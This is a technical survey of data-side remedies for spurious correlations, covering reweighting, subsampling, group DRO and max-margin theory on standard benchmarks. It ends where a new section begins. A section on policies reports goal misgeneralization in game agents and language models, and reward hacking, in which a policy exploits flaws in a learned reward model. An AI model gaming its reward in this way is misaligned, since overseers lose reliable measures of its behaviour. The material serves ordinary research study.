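# Reweighting data and adding counterfactual examples to counter spurious correlations

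## Spurious correlations, groups and how remedies are scored

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in a training set but not in general. A model trained on such data can score well by using the feature alone, without learning what its developers wanted it to recognise, and it then makes mistakes wherever the link doesn't hold. Many remedies work on the data rather than on the model. Researchers discard examples or give some of them more weight, retrain the last layer of a network on a better balanced set, remove the examples from which the model learns to rely on the feature, or make new examples in which the feature changes but the correct label stays the same.

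### Birds and backgrounds

The textbook example is Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards, count as waterbirds; every other species counts as a landbird. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The intended target, meaning what the developers want the model to predict, is the kind of bird. The background is a proxy, meaning that it correlates with the intended target in training but may not do so elsewhere, for example in pictures of ducks in a wood.

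Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization, looks for the model parameters θ with the smallest average loss over all n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the model, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not distinguish the bird from its background. A rule that used only the background would misclassify just 240 of the 4,795 training images, an accuracy of 95%.

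A large network can memorize 240 images, so it can reach zero training error in more than one way. It can learn to recognize the birds and memorize the images where that is hard, or it can learn the backgrounds and memorize the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that training tends towards the solution that requires less memorization. If the exceptions are few and the background is easier to recognize than the bird, that solution uses the background. They support the argument with simulations and an analysis of a simplified linear model, so it remains plausible but unproven for deep networks. It is consistent with results on real images, where large models classify every waterbird on land correctly in training but misclassify many new ones.

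### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the proxy. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups, which are rare in the training data and in which the proxy predicts the wrong class. A group label identifies which group an example belongs to, so annotators can assign one only after the proxy has been identified.

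Sorting the average loss by group shows why the average is a poor guide:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g$$

Each group g contributes its own mean loss L in proportion to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose barely more than one point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

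$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(\theta) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f_\theta(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ in group } g\big)$$

The background-only rule scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. Real networks have a smaller gap. Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group with standard training. A more recent classifier, in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), correctly classifies 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

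Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would have too few images to measure at the training proportions. The background-only rule would therefore score 50% on a plain average over the test set. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which is how they calculate their 97.3% average.

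### The four benchmarks

Researchers usually test remedies on Waterbirds and three other datasets. The training counts below come from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Class | Training examples with one value of the proxy | With the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
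| | Waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| | Blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 without negation | 11,158 with negation |
| | Entailment | 67,376 without negation | 1,521 with negation |
| | Neutral | 66,630 without negation | 1,992 with negation |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 without identity | 90,337 with identity |
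| | Toxic | 12,731 without identity | 17,784 with identity |

Published tables label the Waterbirds groups differently. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same table. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give 4,795 training images and name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56, which agrees with Hill and colleagues. The other version swaps both the class names and the background names. The error doesn't change the group sizes or the 95% correlation, which is probably why it has gone uncorrected, but a reader who relies on it will think waterbirds are the more common class, when 77% of the training images show landbirds.

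Waterbirds is an awkward test for models that never trained on it because its images are composites. *SpurLens* (2025) tried it on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, and found large gaps in all of them. The paper interprets the gaps as a sign of spurious correlations left over from earlier training, but warns that the artificial look of the images could cause errors by itself.

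CelebA consists of portraits of celebrities. The target is whether the person has blond hair, and the proxy is gender as the dataset records it. Only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so "man" predicts the label much more reliably than "woman" does. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, blond men.

MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment), or does neither (neutral). The proxy for contradiction is the presence of "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence, because the crowd workers who produced the data often used these words when writing contradictions. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the rest. But only 7% of all pairs contain one, so this proxy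 is much milder than a water background is for waterbirds. The rare groups are entailments and neutral pairs with a negation. Contradictions with a negation are also fewer than those without, but the proxy gives the right answer for them.

CivilComments contains comments from online discussions, and the target is whether a comment is toxic. The proxy is the mention of a demographic identity: male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. Comments that mention one are toxic about twice as often as comments that do not (16.4% against 7.9%). A model that relies on these mentions will flag harmless comments about people with these identities. *Fisher-Glass Learning* reports that the worst group is non-toxic comments that mention Black people, with 44.0% accuracy, which means the classifier called more than half of them toxic.

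Researchers use two versions of CivilComments. The table above merges the eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplies the data split, keeps the identities separate. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that eight identities and two labels make sixteen groups, which overlap when a comment mentions several identities. Standard training in *WILDS* reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst of the sixteen groups. The worst-group score tends to be lower with many small groups than with a few large ones, so worst-group scores from the two versions are not comparable.

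Worst-group scores are also noisy. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph moves the score by more than half a point, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one of their standard-training results. A lead of two or three points on CelebA therefore means little without repeated runs. Tuning affects scores even more. On Waterbirds, standard training scores 60.0% in the experiment described above but 85.5% in the work of Idrissi and colleagues, who picked the best of 50 settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

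### The same failure in a policy

A classifier sorts its inputs into classes, while a policy chooses actions or writes responses. Agents that play video games are policies, and so are language models, which turn a prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, rather than a correct label to match. For such a policy, the counterpart of a spurious feature is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal during training.

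Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. This excludes failures of competence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast two failures of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck and achieved nothing. When its partner took the wrong route, it followed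 competently and did worse than if it had done nothing, because it accumulated negative reward.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, draw a fairly exact parallel between game levels and groups. They sort levels by whether the best way to pursue the proxy goal is also a best way to pursue the true one. Levels where it is not correspond to minority groups. If these levels are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere is still close to optimal on average.

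Language models show the effect too. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained several on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was always accurate. On new questions with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, roughly chance. The same model trained on shuffled options scored about 67%. In about 29% of the first model's answers, the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose the wrong letter, so the low score was not simply due to a loss of arithmetic ability. Larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected.

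In these cases the reward itself was sound. For open-ended writing, developers usually have no such reward and train a reward model: a model that learns from human or AI preferences to score responses, and whose scores then steer the training of the policy. In the notation of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training pushes up the expected score

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_P(x,y)\big]$$

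where x is a prompt, y a response written by the policy π, and r the reward model's score. The reward model is a product of training data and can pick up a proxy of its own. The policy that then exploits it is doing what the reward favours, so the fault lies in the reward and not in how the policy generalized. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how optimization tends to settle on whatever the evaluator readily scores highly and the policy can readily produce more of. The data in need of repair are then the preferences, whereas for the CoinRun agent they are the game levels.

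### Where the data can change

Reviews classify the remedies slightly differently. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) divides data-side remedies into resampling, curation, and augmentation or synthesis, while *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) also lists methods that fine-tune all of an already biased model or only its final layer. A developer with a skewed training set can thus choose which examples to use, whether to create new ones, and which part of the network to train on them.

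Subsampling, reweighting and removal change how much each example counts. They need no new data, but they can only work with the exceptions already present. In Waterbirds, a developer can give more weight to the 56 waterbirds on land. Mishra and colleagues trained on questions that included no exceptions, and no weighting scheme can amplify an empty group. A developer would then have to collect new examples or make counterfactual ones, which change one factor of a real example and keep the others, such as the same gull in front of a forest. The developer can train the whole network on the altered data, or freeze a trained network and fit only a new final layer on a balanced set. The second option takes less compute, but Hill and colleagues point out that it depends on the earlier layers having already learned features of the bird as well as the background.

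## Balancing the training data by class or by group

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the kind of bird only because images where the two match far outnumber the exceptions. The most direct remedy is to even out the numbers. Developers can do this in three ways, each of which can balance either the classes or the groups. Balancing the classes requires only the class labels that every classification dataset already has, while balancing the groups also requires a group label for every training example.

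### Subsampling, upsampling and upweighting

Suppose n training examples fall into K classes (or K groups), with n_k examples in the k-th and m in the smallest. Subsampling keeps m randomly chosen examples from each and discards the rest, which leaves Km examples. The developer makes this selection once, before training.

Upsampling keeps the whole dataset but changes how often each example comes up. Networks train on small batches, and to fill each place in a batch the procedure first picks a class or group, all with equal probability, and then picks one of its examples at random. An example i from class or group k(i) therefore comes up with probability

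$$P(i) = \frac{1}{K\, n_{k(i)}}$$

Upweighting draws all examples equally often and multiplies their losses by weights instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n}{K\, n_{k(i)}}$$

The weights average 1, so n draws with upsampling include example i an average of w_i times. Upsampling and weighting the loss therefore push the model in the same direction on average, and both count as reweighting. Terms vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" only for upsampling, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls subsampling "subsetting".

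For Waterbirds, the formulas give these numbers:

| Group | Training images | Left after class subsampling | Left after group subsampling | Class weight | Group weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 | 56 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 | 56 | 0.65 | 6.51 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 | 2.15 | 21.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 | 2.15 | 1.13 |
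| All | 4,795 | 2,226 | 224 | | |

With group weights, one waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one landbird on land, and each group contributes a quarter of the total loss. Class weights don't remove the correlation between class and background, so a rule that used only the background would still score 95% on the class-balanced data, and 50% on the group-balanced data.

Class balancing can still help if the rarest group belongs to the rarer class. In CelebA, balancing the classes means discarding more than four in five of the portraits without blond hair, which raises blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training set.

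Group subsampling can give a lower worst-group error than group weighting, even though it discards most of the training data. It keeps 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, 56 from each of four groups, and 3.4% of CelebA. In Sagawa and colleagues' study of model size, a large network trained on that 3.4% misclassified 15.1% of its worst group. A small network trained on all of CelebA with group weights misclassified 25.6%, and larger networks trained with those weights did worse.

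### Group distributionally robust optimization

The weights above depend only on how large a group is, and a small group isn't necessarily a hard one. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues, who adapted it to large neural networks, replaced the average loss with the mean loss L of the worst group:

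$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here the q are group weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm moves towards that extreme gradually. At each step it first updates the weights, in a formula that Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write as

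$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

where η sets the speed. It then updates the model's parameters with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 1.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. After one step the harder group has 52% of the weight, and if the losses stayed the same it would have 98% after 50 steps. Normally its loss falls as the model learns, and the weight moves on to whichever group is then the worst. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

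Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with fixed group weights, which they implemented by upsampling. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with standard training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the same three methods reached 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, fixed weights did slightly worse than standard training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

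Some set of fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. This may not hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The paper gives a counterexample with two data points. A compromise between them has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a solution that fits one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

Group DRO needs strong regularization (a constraint on how closely the network can fit its data) or early stopping, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group. Even then, overfitting affects small groups more. In one regularized Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for landbirds on land, the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term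 C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%.

The method also assumes that a high loss means poor performance, which isn't always true. Bartelds and colleagues trained speech recognizers on several languages, treating each language as a group, and used a loss that tends to grow with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings and therefore a high loss, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognized best. A group whose loss stays high for reasons other than poor performance can eventually take all the weight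 from the others. Their version divides the loss in the exponent by the group's current weight plus a constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains weight more slowly. They also computed the losses on batches of similar total duration. Together, the two changes lowered the error on the worst language in all five sets of languages they tested, by up to 47.1%.

Two newer variants address the same weakness. *STaR-DRO* (2026) caps the weights and emphasizes only groups that are harder than average. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) updates the weights according to how far each group's loss exceeds its own reference value, so a group that is hard for any model does not automatically gain weight.

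### The 2021 comparison

By 2021 researchers had proposed elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simply balancing the data would work as well. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ResNet50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained language model, BERT, on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, five times each. They chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so even the methods that ignored groups in training needed group labels for that data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

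| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Class upsampling | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group upsampling | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
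| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Class upsampling also beat the 74.1% average of Just Train Twice, a two-stage method that repeats the examples a first model got wrong. Group DRO had the best average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averaged 81.3%, the same as group upsampling and slightly below group subsampling's 82.2%. Group subsampling was also by far the fastest, at 5 minutes per pass through its data compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommended trying subsampling first. They also wondered whether benchmarks that a model can handle with so little data are too easy.

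They attribute the MultiNLI result to its mild proxy, since few sentence pairs contain a negation word and a model has to learn other features anyway. Full balancing removes the correlation, but it requires discarding most of the data or repeating a few rare pairs so often that training must stop early. Group DRO can give the rare groups some extra weight without making them count as much as the others. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which fixed weights failed on MultiNLI.

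Class subsampling on CivilComments did ten points worse than standard training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the random selection may have missed most examples of the worst group, and they advise against the method in general. The group sizes do not obviously support this explanation, since class subsampling leaves about 61,000 comments, including some 11,600 harmless ones that mention an identity. Group subsampling scored 71.8% with only about 51,000 comments, so the loss of data alone cannot explain the drop. The mix of groups cannot explain it either, because class upsampling produces the same mix on average and scored 67.5%.

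Balancing is still a standard baseline. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for evaluating and improving robustness to changes in where data come from, describes both resampling and reweighting and cites the 2021 results in their favour. But experiments since 2021 have changed the advice on which form of balancing to use and how long to train.

### Collapse late in training

The upsampling scores in the table depend on stopping training at the right moment. Idrissi and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy peak early and then decline with class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO, while it stayed stable with group subsampling. When they considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping, group upsampling lost 12 points on average and group subsampling lost 1.5.

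In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the best group-upsampled Waterbirds model stopped training after three epochs. By then it would have trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but on only about two thirds of the images of landbirds on land, because random draws had not yet reached the rest. The researchers point out that upsampling with early stopping therefore works much like subsampling.

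LaBonte and colleagues trained models without this careful tuning. They used standard settings and, instead of stopping early, trained until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. With both class upsampling and class upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers believe the models overfitted the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men, because both methods make each of those examples count several times as much as an example from the larger class. Stopping early at the right time seemed to prevent this drop, but finding that time usually requires group labels.

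Group balancing does not avoid the problem. Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with balanced groups and saw large drops for upsampling and upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and for upweighting on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, upweighting caused only a mild decline. The size of the weights alone can't easily explain this difference, since the largest group weight is 21.4 in Waterbirds but only 5.3 in CivilComments, where the drop was much larger. For MultiNLI, the researchers suggest that the weights amplify noise in the rare groups.

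### When subsampling discards too much

Class subsampling did not collapse in these experiments, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues trace this to the 184 images of landbirds on water, a small group inside the larger class. Equalizing the classes cuts the number of landbirds by a factor of 3.31, which leaves about 56 of these images. In CelebA, the larger class contains similar numbers of women and men, so subsampling does not shrink an already small group, and it was the best class-balancing method there. The general warning from 2021 was therefore too broad, since class subsampling can work well unless the larger class contains a small minority group.

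The number of images lost is only part of the explanation. Group subsampling also cuts the landbirds on water to 56, yet Hill and colleagues found that it performs well on Waterbirds. It leaves only 56 landbirds on land, whereas class subsampling leaves about 1,057. Cutting a minority group therefore seems to do the most harm when the majority group in the same class stays much larger.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise for developers without group labels. They discarded examples from the larger class until it was, say, two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upsampled the smaller class to match. At a ratio of 2:1 on Waterbirds, this keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 under plain class subsampling. The mixture beat all three simple forms of class balancing on Waterbirds (81.1%, at 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, at 3:1), but plain class subsampling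 was best on CelebA (74.1%). Upsampling to an intermediate ratio without discarding anything worked less well than the mixture.

The effect of model size also depended on the balancing method. LaBonte and colleagues found that, with a suitable method, larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. With an unsuitable method or no balancing, larger models did no better or did worse.

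Another drawback of random selection is that results from a small subset depend heavily on which examples happen to remain. *SAGE* (2026) retrained only the last layer of a network on balanced sets of either real or generated images, using the same set size and estimated groups for both. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% with real images and 85.9% with generated ones; on CelebA, it was 69.0% with real images and 79.5% with generated ones. The paper attributes the gap to variation in which real images are selected. The generated images may also have added variety that the original photographs lacked, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

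### Whether equal weights are best

All these procedures aim for equal numbers or equal total weights, which may be the wrong goal when data is limited. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples and found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, explain why this can happen. Equal weights correct the bias towards the majority, but they also make the model depend heavily on the few minority examples it has, including their noise. The researchers work out the best compromise for a linear regression with two groups that differ only by a constant offset. If the smaller group makes up a share p_tr of the training data and p_te of the test data, its best share of the total weight is approximately

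$$p^* = \frac{p_{te} + \kappa\, p_{tr}}{1+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\, p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input features, n the number of training examples, and a₁ − a₀ the offset between the groups. Take a group that makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data, with 49 features and both the noise variance and the offset equal to 1. With 1,000 examples, the group should get about 27% of the weight, well short of the 50% that full balancing would give it. With 100,000 examples the best share is 49.5%, so full balancing is almost exactly right.

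Deep networks have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues adjusted the group weights according to their effect on validation loss. They applied this to five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer. The accuracy score for which the weights were tuned improved significantly at the 10% level in 12 of the 15 cases. Only five gains exceeded one point, and the largest was 5.61. The benefit was clearest on Waterbirds, which has the least data, as the theory predicts.

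Weights can also vary within a group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, which weights each example by how well it fits a reference distribution. In Waterbirds, it gives high weights to birds on the unusual background and to images in the majority groups whose backgrounds lie between land and water. POTER needs group labels only for validation data, and its worst-group accuracy matches or exceeds that of several methods that use group labels for the whole training set.

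## Why example weights can stop working in networks that fit all their data

Upsampling and upweighting often lost their benefit late in training, while group subsampling kept its. One explanation is that weights influence which errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so with enough training the weights may hardly affect the result.

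### The maximum-margin boundary

Take a linear classifier with parameters θ and labels y of +1 or −1, which predicts the sign of θ·x. The margin of an example, m = y θ·x, is positive if the classifier gets it right. When the margins are large, the weighted logistic loss (the two-class form of the usual cross-entropy loss) is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\, e^{-m_i} \;=\; \sum_i e^{-(m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

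A weight w therefore has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, ln w, from the margin. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land get 62 times the weight of landbirds on land, which amounts to a margin difference of about 4.1.

Now suppose the data are separable, meaning that some θ classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent can then keep lowering the loss by making θ longer, which increases every margin without moving the boundary. The margins grow without limit, and a fixed difference of 4.1 matters less and less. Almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so the boundary gradually turns until its nearest examples are as far away as possible:

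$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\; \min_i\; y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i$$

This maximum-margin boundary doesn't depend on the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give an intuitive reason. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the extra copies don't change where the examples nearest the boundary lie. Subsampling can change the boundary because it may discard some of those nearest examples.

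The approach to this boundary is very slow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, show that after t steps the direction of θ differs from the maximum-margin direction by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest possible margin, and M limits how extreme the weights are. The vector p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, and D_KL measures how much the weights w differ from those shares. The weights thus affect the speed of training but not its end point. Because of the logarithm, halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Weights can therefore matter throughout a training run of realistic length.

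If the data are not separable, the example weights have a lasting effect on the part the model cannot separate. Xu and colleagues also extend the argument to some nonlinear networks. They show that with vanishingly weak regularization, the best achievable margin is the same for any example weights.

### Experiments with extreme weights

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave in this way. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 cat pictures and 5,000 dog pictures, with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave about the same share as no weighting.

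Networks trained with different weights also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Each weighting's label was the majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation, but the agreement still suggests that the weights had little lasting effect.

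The effect of the weights faded slowly when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle.

Some forms of regularization preserved part of the effect:

| Change to training | Did the weights still matter after long training? |
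|---|---|
| L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters | Partly |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | No |
| Batch normalization, which rescales activations within the network | Partly |
| Flipping 5% of the training labels | Hardly at all |

The results for L2 regularization and dropout fit the theory, because an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout does not. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain the results for batch normalization, since networks trained with it still had large parameters in their final layer. They also object that L2 regularization makes the effect of an example weight depend on an unrelated setting, with no principled way to choose that setting.

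L2 regularization may not be reliable either. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that example weights mainly affect predictions early in training. L2 regularization restored their influence in a test with two image classes but not in one with imbalanced classes.

Subsampling had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed training examples of one animal, the network classified more test images as the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this.

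### A core feature, a spurious feature and noise

These experiments varied class weights and contained no deliberate proxy. In their study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues used a toy model to show why the maximum-margin boundary can rely on one. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both +1 or −1. In the majority groups a equals y, and in the minority groups it is the opposite. The input has three parts:

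$$x_{core} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{core}), \qquad x_{spu} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma^2_{spu}), \qquad x_{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2_{noise}}{N} I_N\right)$$

The core feature corresponds to the bird and the spurious feature to the background. The N noise features contain no information about the label, but when N is large they identify each example, because the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorize a training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its parameters, which corrects its prediction on that example with almost no effect on the others.

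Each memorized example makes the parameter vector longer. Finding the maximum-margin boundary is equivalent to finding the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so the solution tends to avoid memorization. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a fraction of all the examples. With constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, the squared lengths satisfy

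$$\|w_{\text{use spurious}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{min}}{\sigma^2_{noise}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2_{noise}}$$

The first bound applies to the best model that ignores the core feature, and the second to every model that ignores the spurious one. If the minority count n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the shortest solution relies on the spurious feature.

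Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features for memorizing examples, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without any such features, a reweighted model can keep this error below one quarter. The proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a much higher ratio than in the benchmarks. But in simulations with a ratio of only 9 to 1, the worst-group error was still 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. On CelebA, it exceeded 60% for group-weighted networks that fitted all the training data.

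The toy model also shows why subsampling avoids the problem. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 of 4,795 images to memorize. If a rule based on the bird fails on one image in ten, it leaves about 480, so the background rule requires less memorization. After group subsampling, the background rule fails on 112 of 224 images and the bird rule on about 22, so the bird rule requires less. Group weights do not change the count of 240, because giving an image more weight is like adding copies of it, and a network that memorizes the image fits all the copies too.

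Idrissi and colleagues used a version with 1,200 noise features and a core feature that, used alone, would misclassify only about one in 10¹¹ examples. The model could therefore fit all the data without memorization. But they multiplied the spurious feature by 4 and the noise by 20, and left the core feature at its original scale. Models learn features with a larger scale faster, and with standard training the model again used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise for the minority. With group subsampling, the model used the core feature. Group upsampling had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right time.

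Group weights help early in training but lose their effect later. When all the parameters are zero, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to its weight. With group weights, the majority and minority contributions cancel for the spurious feature's parameter, while all the groups push the core feature's parameter in the same direction. The model therefore starts by learning the core feature. Later, it fits individual examples through their noise, and its decision boundary moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which does not depend on the weights.

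This complicates Xu and colleagues' recommendation to give larger weights to examples near the boundary, which they suggest because it speeds up the approach to the maximum margin. In the toy model, the larger weights would lead the model sooner to a boundary that relies on the spurious feature.

### Weights that change during training

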